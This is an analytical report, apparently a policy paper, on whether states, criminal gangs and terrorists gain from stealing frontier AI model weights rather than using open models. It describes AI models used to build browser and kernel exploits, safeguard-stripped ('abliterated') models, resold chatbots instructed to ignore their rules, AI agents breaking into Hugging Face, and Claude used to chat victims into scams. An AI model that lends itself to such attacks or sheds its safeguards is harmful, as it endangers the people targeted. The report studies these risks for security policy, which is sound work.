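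For most of this work, a slightly better model is only slightly more useful. A stolen model might write a more convincing email, but a free one already writes a good one. Iran's hackers used Gemini even though Google could watch them and close their accounts, so they seem to have cared more about convenience or quality than about secrecy. But Google can see much more of what people do with Gemini than with open models, so an Iranian group that had moved its most sensitive work to a downloaded model might hardly appear in these reports.

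Iran's usual operations look like OC3, and its best might reach OC4. It could afford an OC4 operation, which RAND says costs up to $10 million. But exploiting the known WinRAR flaw and sending targeted emails are ordinary methods, and getting terabytes of weights out of an AI laboratory would take skills beyond those described in these reports.

### North Korea

North Korea's hackers use AI on a larger scale. Google's May report describes one group, APT45, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published software flaws and test attacks that others had written to exploit them. Google thinks managing so many attacks would be impractical without AI. An open model suits this work because the hackers can repeat the prompts as often as their machines allow and nobody can ban them.

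A group Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE has attacked cryptocurrency platforms in the United States and Europe through the AI tools their programmers use. It altered a settings file so that starting Claude Code also downloaded a back door, as Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports. Programmers at AI companies use such tools too, so the technique might work as a first step into a laboratory, but it would not get a thief to the weights if the company had isolated them properly.

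North Korea might also get into an AI company through remote work, since it gets its own people hired for remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Microsoft's annual report on digital threats (2025) covers the country under the heading "Revenue generation and remote workers". Anthropic says its protections don't cover sophisticated insiders, but a remote contractor is unlikely to have access to weights, and SL3 requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions. Such a worker would probably be more useful for learning how the company's systems fit together than for stealing weights.

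North Korea's best operations rate as OC4. The FBI blamed the country for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, 150 times the budget RAND assumes for an OC4 operation. That success also gives North Korea a reason not to steal model weights. Stealing cryptocurrency brings in money at once, whereas a team that steals a model must still find a buyer, or find a use for it and machines to run it on.

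### Partners of the United States

Japan, Singapore, India and many European countries also lack a company at the frontier, but they can buy access to the best American models. For most purposes, this access serves them as well as a stolen copy would, so they have no good reason to spy on an ally to avoid paying for it.

Partners also build on Chinese models. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, developed with some government funding, as Japan's largest model. It turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* adds that Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, builds on Alibaba's Qwen, as does another Japanese model that received public money. These governments wanted models adapted to their own needs, and open weights let them build them legally.

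States are more tempted to steal a model when they can't buy access to it, as with Mythos Preview or the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. A partner that was not among the selected users would have the same defensive reason as a Chinese power company to want the model. It might also want a copy in case Washington cut it off later.

But a partner has other ways to get access. Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models with their safeguards switched off, so at least one ally can study restricted abilities by agreement. A government that wants its electricity grid checked can ask an organisation that has the model for help. A partner caught stealing could also lose its accounts, its intelligence sharing and its access to chips, which is much worse than what Russia would face. Several partners have intelligence services that could mount an OC4 operation, but the weights seem unlikely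 to be worth that risk, except perhaps to a government that already expected a break with Washington.

### What one hacking unit could do with a few chips

The shortage of chips matters much less to a small group. GLM-5.3, the strongest open model for hacking, needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026). Two H200s have 282 gigabytes. The 217-gigabyte version is heavily compressed, to about two and a half bits for each of the model's roughly 700 billion parameters, and probably performs worse. At one byte per parameter, the model needs about 700 gigabytes, which fits comfortably in one machine with eight H200s.

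Suppose that machine produces 500 tokens a second, or about 43 million a day. The speed is an invented figure and probably low. Lyptus Research allowed up to ten million tokens for a long hacking task, so the unit could make four attempts a day, or roughly 1,500 a year. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 12% of its attempts. Real targets are much harder, since the benchmark supplies the flaw's location and the repair. If the success rate against real software were a hundred times lower, the unit would still get about two working attacks a year from one machine, and a couple of previously unknown flaws could be very useful to an intelligence service.

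But to monitor a population of 100 million by having the same model process 1,000 tokens per person per day, a government would need about 2,300 such machines, or 18,500 chips. Reading text takes less computing than writing it, so the real number might be several times smaller, but it would still be in the thousands. A stolen model would be of little use to a government without those chips.

Hackers complain about costs. *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes a Google report that calls the price of premium models and powerful computers one of the main barriers for attackers. Some steal computing power instead. ynet describes a Chinese espionage group, UNC6508, that breaks into organisations' cloud accounts and runs open models there, which costs the group nothing and avoids the monitoring on commercial services. Russia, Iran or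 North Korea could do the same.

Running a model on hacked servers is riskier with a stolen model than with an open one. Attackers caught running GLM-5.3 lose some computing power and can download the model again elsewhere. If the victim finds an unreleased American model, the attackers have revealed the theft and perhaps handed over a copy that the developer can identify. A careful thief would therefore keep stolen weights on its own machines, which requires at least a few chips.

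The chip limit therefore doesn't prevent small-scale use of either stolen or open models. A hacking unit would gain from theft to the extent that a model like GPT-6 Astra is better than the open GLM-5.3, and Astra did far better in Irregular's simulated attacks. That difference is large for a group that wants the model to do everything, but experienced Russian or North Korean hackers can step in where the weaker model gets stuck, so they would probably gain less from the stolen one than those results suggest.

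### Code-breaking and years of stored messages

A codebreaking agency might want a stolen model even if it could run almost nothing else. The argument below is an inference from how such agencies work, not from any report that one has planned such a theft.

Two computers that set up an encrypted connection normally use a mathematical method to agree on a secret key, then scramble their messages with it. An agency that records the connection can work out the key and read the messages later if it learns to break the method. The US National Security Agency says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of decrypting it one day, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later" (CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*).

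A code-breaking method stays useful for an unusually long time. Attacks that exploit a software flaw stop working on every computer that gets the repair, but moving to stronger encryption protects only new messages. Nobody can re-encrypt the ones an agency recorded five years ago. Some of those will be worthless by now, but others may identify an informant who is still working.

Finding a weakness in a cipher could take only modest computing, because a few machines can run a model on a single problem, whereas a chat service has to answer millions of people. Applying the method might still be expensive, and some methods need a quantum computer larger than any yet built. The method Anthropic announced at the end of November against newer, "post-quantum" encryption is one of these. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which assesses research in the field, considers such threats largely hypothetical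 for now.

There are two good objections to stealing a model to read stored messages. First, if open models reach the same ability within a year, an agency with five-year-old recordings loses little by waiting, and it can then read them without stealing anything. Second, AI companies have been publishing their findings. A published method warns defenders, but it also helps anyone who already holds recordings, for free.

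Theft would make sense, then, for an ability that open models will not soon reach or a method that the developer keeps secret. In the second case, an agency would do better to steal the method, which might fit in a short document, than terabytes of weights. CBS News raises this possibility, noting that AI companies have recently proved vulnerable to hacking. Russia probably has the most to gain of the three, because it has the largest intelligence services and presumably the largest store of recordings. But no AI company has announced a practical way to break the encryption that most people use today, so an agency would be gambling on what the model might discover.

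### Why Z.ai held back GLM-5.3

Everything so far depends on someone continuing to publish good open models. Z.ai, one of the main Chinese developers, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights, saying it would release them within two weeks. According to Cornelißen, Z.ai explained that the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws and that the company wanted to strengthen its protections first.

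Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. The benchmark gives points for incomplete attacks, so these scores are much higher than the share of attempts that fully succeeded. Z.ai also reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. British and American government testers had independently measured GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, so Z.ai's figures look honest.

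Z.ai gave selected security partners two weeks to evaluate GLM-5.3 and, during that time, warned organisations about flaws in their systems, according to the newsletter item *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. The warnings probably did more good than any change to the model, because people can strip the refusals out of open weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under "abliterated", the term for models whose refusals have been removed.

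GLM-5.3 also shows how much a developer can improve an open model without training a new base model. Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model* reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. Its higher score on ExploitBench therefore came mostly from further training. A state that already has GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 could try to train it further in the skills the state cares about. This would take expertise and chips, but far fewer chips than training a new model.

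### Beijing's proposed limits

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's list of controlled exports. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of a large model if it took at least 10^26 calculations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten best on some recognised measure. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold and only four, including Kimi K3, had reached the parameter threshold. The ranking test could cover many more models, because rankings disagree and a model can be in the top ten on one narrow measure.

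The draft also has large exceptions. It doesn't cover models that companies have already published, so anyone who has GLM-5.3 can keep it. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), describes a proposal to license open releases automatically but warns companies not to rely on this until the final rules appear. Registration before export is already compulsory, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed it for open releases by 22 October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The rest was still a proposal in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

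Webster (2026) argued in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not settled the balance. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reads the October draft similarly in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*. She thinks Beijing is showing that it could stop the flow of models without yet doing so.

Chinese companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their newest models. If other companies follow, open models could keep up with closed ones in general ability while falling further behind in hacking. Epoch's general index would then understate a state hacking unit's incentive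 to steal.

### If the releases stopped

In the invented example from earlier, the thief expected to lose 1 unit because open models wiped out the stolen model's advantage of 10 units a month within four months. If a halt meant that nobody published better models, the advantage would not shrink and would total 120 units over a year. With the same odds and costs, the thief would then expect to gain 19 units. Even if the stolen model lost half its usefulness as defenders improved, the expected gain would be 7.

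The benefit of stealing a frontier model would also grow. The best models have been improving by about 14 points a year on Epoch's index, so after a year without new open models, their lead over open models would widen from eight points to about 22. A state that could not steal a model the first time would have a stronger reason to try again.

A halt to open releases in China would not necessarily cut everyone off, however. OpenAI, Meta and Google also publish open models, though the Chinese ones have been stronger. The Chinese draft would not restrict online services, so Russians and Iranians could still use Chinese models through an account if they were willing to let a Chinese company see their requests. Beijing might also block a model's open release but license it to Russia on its own terms, which would give Moscow less reason to steal from an American company and more reason to stay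 on good terms with China.

North Korea or Iran might get no such offer. If Z.ai and Moonshot stopped publishing weights, their unreleased models would become worth stealing too, and a hacking group that couldn't get into Anthropic might target those companies instead.

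## Criminal groups

Criminals want money, so they value a stolen model only for what it adds to their income. That income depends largely on how many victims they can reach, how skilled they are, how quickly they act and what each attempt costs. A better model helps with all of these, but free models already provide much of that help.

Scams used to take a lot of labour because somebody had to write to each victim. A Chinese gang used Claude to write the code for more than 20 dating apps and to chat with users as an invented person and coax them into paying, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude usato per sviluppare armi, sorveglianza e truffe*, an Italian summary of Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. A more capable model might chat a little more convincingly, but people fell for clumsier scripts long before chatbots existed.

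Skill works more like a threshold, because for someone selling malware, the model either produces a working program or doesn't. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone was selling ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, for $400 to $1,200 a copy, and apparently could not have written it without Claude. The open models of late 2026 are far better at programming than the Claude of mid-2025, so the same person could now probably write it with one of them, without a Claude account.

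Attackers have to exploit a flaw before it is repaired. Digital Today, citing Google's M-Trends 2026 report, reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in a program called Marimo after 9 hours and 41 minutes. The median company took 43 days to repair a critical flaw in 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to Verizon figures in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). A model that saved attackers another ten hours would extend a 43-day opportunity by about 1%, but it would matter more against the few companies that patch within a day.

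### What criminals use now

ShinyHunters, a group that steals companies' data on a large scale, is among the best-documented criminal users of AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, includes several operations linked to the group. Infostart's *Most androidos alkalmazásokból segített felhasználói adatokat lopni az AI* (2026) describes how one member used ten cloud servers to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and other secrets that programmers had left in them. The system posted its findings to a Telegram group in real time.

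In one break-in, the thieves took more than a terabyte of data, including bank card and national identity numbers. In another, against a software supplier, AI agents collected over 2,100 login tokens from 40 corporate systems in 34 hours, according to 24tv.ua's *Звіт Anthropic про зловживання Claude розкриває деталі масштабних кібератак*. Anthropic thinks AI did almost all the work.

The misuse cases in Anthropic's report involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one, a case of distillation, involved Fable or the Mythos class. This suggests that criminals can do a great deal of damage without the best model. But Fable 5 was available for only about the last three months of the period the report covers, it has filters against some hacking tasks, and Anthropic can't report misuse it didn't notice.

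Criminal use of AI is changing, according to an earlier Anthropic study of 832 banned accounts. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched the accounts' activity to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of hacking techniques. According to AESOP Academy (2026), about two-thirds of the accounts (67.3%) had turned to AI for help in preparing an attack, for example by writing malware. Over the year, the proportion of users who posed a medium or high risk grew from 33% to 56%. Use of AI for phishing (tricking people with fake messages) fell 8.6%, while its use for finding accounts inside systems the attacker had already entered rose 8.9%.

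Anthropic chooses which accounts to investigate, so some of this shift may reflect what it was looking for. If the shift is real, it gives criminals slightly more reason to steal a better model. Open models can write phishing emails about as well as closed ones, but AISI found that they are further behind closed ones on long attacks inside a network than on short tasks.

Criminals have also used AI to find a flaw that nobody had reported, known as a zero-day because the software's maker has had no days to repair it. In May 2026 Google announced that a criminal group had used AI to build an attack on such a flaw, which let the group bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source administration tool. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the group planned to attack many targets at once, but that its own errors probably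 interfered. Google told the tool's maker, which has repaired the flaw. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google says only that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack.

Google doesn't believe the group used Gemini, and Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit* adds that Google's researchers also thought Claude Mythos unlikely, so the group probably used an open model or an ordinary commercial one. It did so before Z.ai released GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3, so a criminal trying the same thing today would have better free tools. But a way past a login check is usually much simpler than an attack that takes over a browser, so the case is weak evidence about the hardest exploits.

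Some criminals sell AI tools to other criminals. In 2023 a seller on hacking forums advertised WormGPT, a chatbot without safeguards that he reportedly built on an old open model. Cato Networks, a security company, found in 2025 that newer products sold under the same name were really xAI's Grok and the open model Mixtral with instructions to ignore their rules. Such sellers can now build on more capable open models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that evaluations by Graphistry and Semgrep in June 2026 found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at security investigation and finding flaws. Sellers may not make much money from altered models now, since anyone can download thousands of them free from Hugging Face.

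### Stolen accounts instead of stolen weights

ShinyHunters also stole API keys for AI services from Anthropic's customers. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use a service through the key owner's account. A thief can use the key to run the model on the developer's computers at the owner's expense, without stealing the weights.

Such keys are far easier to steal than weights because they are scattered across many companies' apps and files, while a developer keeps its weights in a few guarded places. A key is also just a short string of text, whereas the weights of a model like Kimi K3 fill more than 1.5 terabytes, and the thief still has to find machines to run them on.

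Networks of stolen accounts can support very heavy use. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic* reports that Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts between May and July 2026, or about 43,000 per account. Anthropic attributed this distillation campaign to people linked to Alibaba. Punto Informatico reports that such networks rely on stolen API keys, logins and credit cards. The campaign's operators wanted training data, but an extortion gang could use the same methods.

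The developer can close an account, but it may not do so in time. The attackers who targeted the software supplier needed 34 hours. Anthropic's investigation of the 2025 espionage campaign took ten days, and the company banned accounts during that time as it identified them. A criminal who finishes a job in two days can treat accounts as disposable.

Refusals are a bigger problem for criminals. The French nonprofit SaferAI found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many hacking tasks that it couldn't finish the test, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's cases show that refusals slow criminals down but don't always stop them. A gang can also use a closed model for work that looks innocent and an open one for the rest.

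An ordinary stolen account doesn't give access to the restricted models, because OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. But registered organisations have keys that can be stolen too, and their security may be much worse than the developer's. The contractors who used Mythos Preview for two weeks did it with a key. A criminal who wants a restricted model would do better to steal a key from an authorised user than to break into Anthropic, at least for a job that takes days. The developer might notice the misuse, but getting in would have taken the criminal little effort.

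### What an attack costs to run

AISI estimated the cost of running its simulated network attacks with a budget of 100 million tokens each. The last column of the table divides $100,000 by those estimates.

| Model | Cost of one long attack run | Runs for $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | about $85 | about 1,180 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | about 2,170 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | about 84,000 |

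AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ. DeepSeek V4-Pro also got less far than the others, so the low cost of its runs partly reflects a weaker attack.

AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, about 45 times less. The comparison favours the cheaper models because it includes only tasks they could already do reliably.

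The difference between an $85 run and a $46 run is irrelevant to a gang that demands $500,000 from a large company, but it matters in crimes that make a little from each of many victims. Suppose a successful break-in is worth $1,000 (an invented figure). An $85 run then breaks even if it succeeds 8.5% of the time, a $46 run at 4.6%, and a $1.19 run at about 0.12%. Cheap models make it worthwhile to attack small firms that no skilled criminal would have bothered with.

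A stolen model costs about as much to run as an open one of the same size, so criminals save no money by stealing a model instead of downloading one. A gang with someone else's API key can use a model without paying for it.

### Epoch's attacks on Firefox

The clearest test of what a criminal could do with a free model came at the end of October 2026. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises a study by Epoch AI of the "patch gap", the time between a software maker publishing a fix and users receiving it. Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so an attacker can read a fix before the version containing it is released, work out what flaw it corrects, and attack people who still have the old version.

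Mozilla labels these repairs as ordinary improvements and leaves out details of the flaw, so an attacker first has to recognise them. Epoch gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version was released. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that the researchers told the model to look for repairs that had not yet reached users and left it to work alone. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything.

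GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. A web page carrying such an attack could steal saved passwords or the login cookies that keep people signed in to websites. If a criminal got a hypothetical 10,000 people to visit the page, the computing would cost ten cents per visitor.

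The $1,000 figure excludes most of what Epoch spent. Its Firefox research cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline copy of the setting. Spread over six versions, that is about $17,000 each. A criminal starting from nothing would have some of the same expenses, although later attacks would be much cheaper than the first.

The six successes also aren't independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same additional, previously unpublished flaw, which helped the model get past Firefox's normal protections. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Attacks of this kind should now be harder, and a repeat of the experiment might not succeed all six times.

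Epoch spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Google Chrome and failed. That failure would matter to criminals because most people use Chrome or a browser built on the same code. Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger open model might change the result, and point to Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due out in November.

Anthropic got a different result with Chrome, but its test was easier because the model was told which flaws to use, while in Epoch's study the task included finding them. Anthropic's researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw, and it built a working attack in eight hours with 20 minutes of human attention. Kumari gives the cost as $20.40.

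None of this involved real victims. Epoch worked offline, described the task to the model as a security exercise, and received no refusals from any provider, including Z.ai. A criminal would also have to get people to visit the web page before the next Firefox update, and these now come out every week.

### Known flaws and deceived people

Most criminals have plenty of ways to break into computer systems. Most cyberattacks exploit known flaws that companies haven't repaired, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Companies have to test a repair before installing it, and many repairs require them to switch systems off. Every security update also gives attackers at least an indirect description of a flaw they can exploit in the systems of anyone who hasn't installed it.

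Turning a software patch into an attack on the flaw it fixes used to require scarce expertise. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 patches to the Windows kernel, whose source code isn't public, and the model built eight complete attacks that took full control of the machine. It built another eight from 18 Firefox patches. Anthropic found that its publicly available models could also build some attacks with their safeguards off, but fewer. The Decoder quotes the company's conclusion that one person could now work through a month's patches in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars.

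That study gives criminals a reason to steal Mythos Preview only if they would benefit from the additional attacks. A criminal who can attack a company through one unrepaired flaw doesn't need eight. GLM-5.3 has since come close to Mythos Preview at building browser attacks, so much of the gap Anthropic measured has closed.

Many crimes don't require a software flaw. ShinyHunters, for example, usually starts by manipulating people or taking over their accounts. Anthropic argues in its September report that AI's ability to build attacks at scale gets too much attention compared with the help it gives at every other stage of a break-in, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data. Open models are good enough for much of that work, and criminals can do the rest by hand.

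If this is right, a gang that spent a million dollars trying to steal weights would be wasting its money. At AISI's prices, the same sum would pay for nearly 22,000 long attack runs with GLM-5.2.

### The defenders' head start

The best reason for criminals to steal a frontier model is to find software flaws that nobody has found yet. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had equally good tools. A criminal with a stolen copy of Mythos Preview could have searched the same software at the same time.

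Firefox had many undiscovered security flaws. Mythos Preview helped Mozilla identify 271 flaws for a single release, Firefox 150, according to Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026). CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that some of the 423 flaws only help an attacker who has already broken into one part of the browser and wants to escape into the rest. An attacker must combine flaws like these with others to take over someone's computer. But a criminal who found a working combination first would have had an attack that nobody was defending against.

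In 2023 the Cl0p gang used one previously unknown flaw in MOVEit, a program for transferring files, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. Coveware, a company that negotiates with extortionists, estimated that the gang would make $75 million to $100 million. This estimate indicates how much an exclusive flaw can earn, but not how much a stolen model would add, because Cl0p did not use a frontier model. A model that reliably found such flaws would be worth far more to an extortion gang than a cheaper way of exploiting known ones.

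A stolen model might give criminals an advantage for only weeks when they attack software whose maker has the same model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April and Mozilla released Firefox 150 on about 21 April, so someone who stole the model on the day of the announcement would have had two to three weeks to use the flaws fixed in that release. Once the fixes were public, the thief could still attack companies that were slow to install them, but other criminals could learn of the same flaws from the fixes.

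Defenders may not be using frontier models to check neglected software, such as the program that runs an old hospital device or a small firm's accounts. A stolen model's advantage there lasts until an open model can find the same flaws, which takes four to seven months from the closed model's release, based on measured lags. RAND describes an OC3 operation as taking several months. A gang that started on the day of release and needed three months would have one to four months of that advantage left.

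A large jump in closed models' ability might give a thief more time before open models catch up. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. On that trend, closed models would have reached its level around November 2026, and open models four to seven months later, between March and June 2027. But GLM-5.3 matched it at building browser attacks in August 2026. Such jumps may therefore give a thief less extra time than their size suggests, though this is one case and one kind of task.

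GLM-5.3 also found an unpublished flaw in Firefox after Mozilla had been searching the code with Mythos Preview for months. The flaw may have been in newer code, or Mythos Preview may have missed it. Either way, a criminal could have found it without stolen weights.

Mozilla argues in *The zero-days are numbered* that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". Previously, it had aimed only to make attacks on Firefox too expensive for anyone without a practically unlimited budget. Epoch's $1,000 attacks, which came several months later, make that optimism look premature, even though they depended on a short gap before each release.

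Henry Papadatos of SaferAI is less hopeful about everyone else. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. Mozilla has specialist engineers and can send fixes directly to its users, while a hospital depends on suppliers who may not have used a frontier model. The blogger at jyn.dev credits Glasswing and Daybreak with a lot of good, but notes that both became paid products after their initial funding, which presumably makes them harder for small organisations to use.

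The head start would not protect anyone from a criminal who stole a model before its developer had shared it with defenders. The thief would search for flaws alone until the developer's partners got access. That period might be longer for a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company never planned to release, although the developer could still use it to look for flaws on other people's behalf.

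### Could a syndicate take the weights?

RAND puts criminal syndicates in its third grade of attacker (OC3), which defences at its security level 3 (SL3) would probably stop. If OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, as the Financial Times reported, a syndicate would probably fail to steal their models.

At SL3, a single employee's access shouldn't be enough to copy the weights, so a gang that stole a password, as ShinyHunters does, would need further access. Bribery could help more than a stolen password. Anthropic doesn't count sophisticated insiders among the threats its protections are meant to stop, and a gang with millions from extortion could offer an engineer several years' salary. But the engineer would risk prison and a very well-paid career, and would have to trust criminals to pay.

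Suppose a gang spends $1 million, the most RAND assumes for an OC3 operation, on an attempt to steal a model, with a 10% chance of success (an invented figure). To break even on average, the gang would have to earn $10 million more from the stolen model than it could with open models and stolen accounts. If the model's advantage lasted four months, that would be $2.5 million a month. Few gangs could expect this, and they would also need machines to run the model and software that worked with it. A gang able to repeat something like the MOVEit thefts might expect to earn that much, but it would have to think that stealing the model was a better use of the $1 million than hiring hackers to find software flaws or buying flaws from people who sell them.

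AI may be making small gangs more capable, which could improve their chances of stealing a frontier model. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic concluded AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. The ShinyHunters cases are good evidence that a few people can now do work that used to need a team. They are weaker evidence that small groups could steal from AI laboratories, because the companies ShinyHunters robbed were probably less well defended.

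Skill alone also doesn't put an attacker in RAND's higher grades. A better model doesn't give a gang a state's ability to place an agent inside a company, intercept equipment before delivery, or wait years for an opening. A gang using GLM-5.3 would be up against a company that can search its own systems with models several months ahead, including ones it hasn't released.

In July 2026, however, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web. The agents ran on OpenAI's models and computers, which ordinary gangs don't have. The break-in also doesn't show that agents could reach closely guarded weights, because Hugging Face mainly hosts models that are already public.

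The larger effect of AI could be on the number of attempts. If each gang has a 10% chance of success and tries independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41% with five gangs and 88% with 20. Real attempts would not be independent, since a laboratory learns from each one it catches. Even so, a laboratory could face a substantial risk of theft even if the attempt were a bad investment for every gang that tried it.

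So far, criminals seem to have preferred stealing access keys to stealing model weights. A gang that broke into an AI lab's systems would probably find customer records and passwords first, and those are easier to copy and use than terabytes of weights. It might still take the weights if it could, because the company would pay to keep them off the internet even if the gang couldn't run them.

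## Terrorists

People who worry about terrorists stealing a frontier model usually have biological or chemical weapons in mind. A criminal may earn a little more from a slightly better model, but a group trying to make such a weapon mostly either succeeds or fails. Stealing a closed model therefore changes the outcome only if that model is good enough to help the group build a working weapon and the open one isn't.

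The threshold differs for every group. Complete novices might fail with either an open-weight model or a stolen one, while a trained virologist might succeed with either. Somebody in between, such as a biology graduate with money and a laboratory, might succeed only with the stolen model. Most of the published evidence is about novices, because the main fear has been that AI could give dangerous skills to many untrained people.

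### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence comes from an experiment in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and let the rest also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

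Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference of one person, and the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it more than two and a half times.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate was 1.3 times, compared with about 2.7 times if the gains had multiplied across the tasks.

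The volunteers with AI did get further before failing. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they finished one of the core tasks, growing cells, about six days sooner. This progress matters because real attackers could take longer than eight weeks. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, and the AI users found AI less helpful as the weeks went by. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that needed the most exact information.

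The trial could have missed a sizeable effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The rates they saw were much lower, and they estimate that this left only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. They also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and advised on its design, but had no authority over the design. The people who judged the samples did not know who had used AI.

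The models in the trial ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology, so the volunteers had something close to what a thief would have. The comparison group is less useful for judging theft, because it had no AI at all, whereas a terrorist who doesn't steal a model can still download one. CAISI rated the open GLM-5.2 level overall with GPT-5.2, which is newer than any model in the trial, so a free model probably now gives a novice at least as much help as the volunteers got. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to be public, and nobody has compared novices using the best closed model with novices using the best open one.

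A real attempt would be harder than the trial in some ways and easier in others. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and their volunteers did not have to hide their work or combine the separate tasks into one project. But the volunteers worked alone for four hours a day and could not study at home, while a terrorist group might have a member with relevant training.

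### Stronger models and more skilled users

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) describes "malicious fine-tuning", in which the researchers trained the model further on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to the web, to make it as capable as they could. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of biological risk. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have added a little biological ability, but not much.

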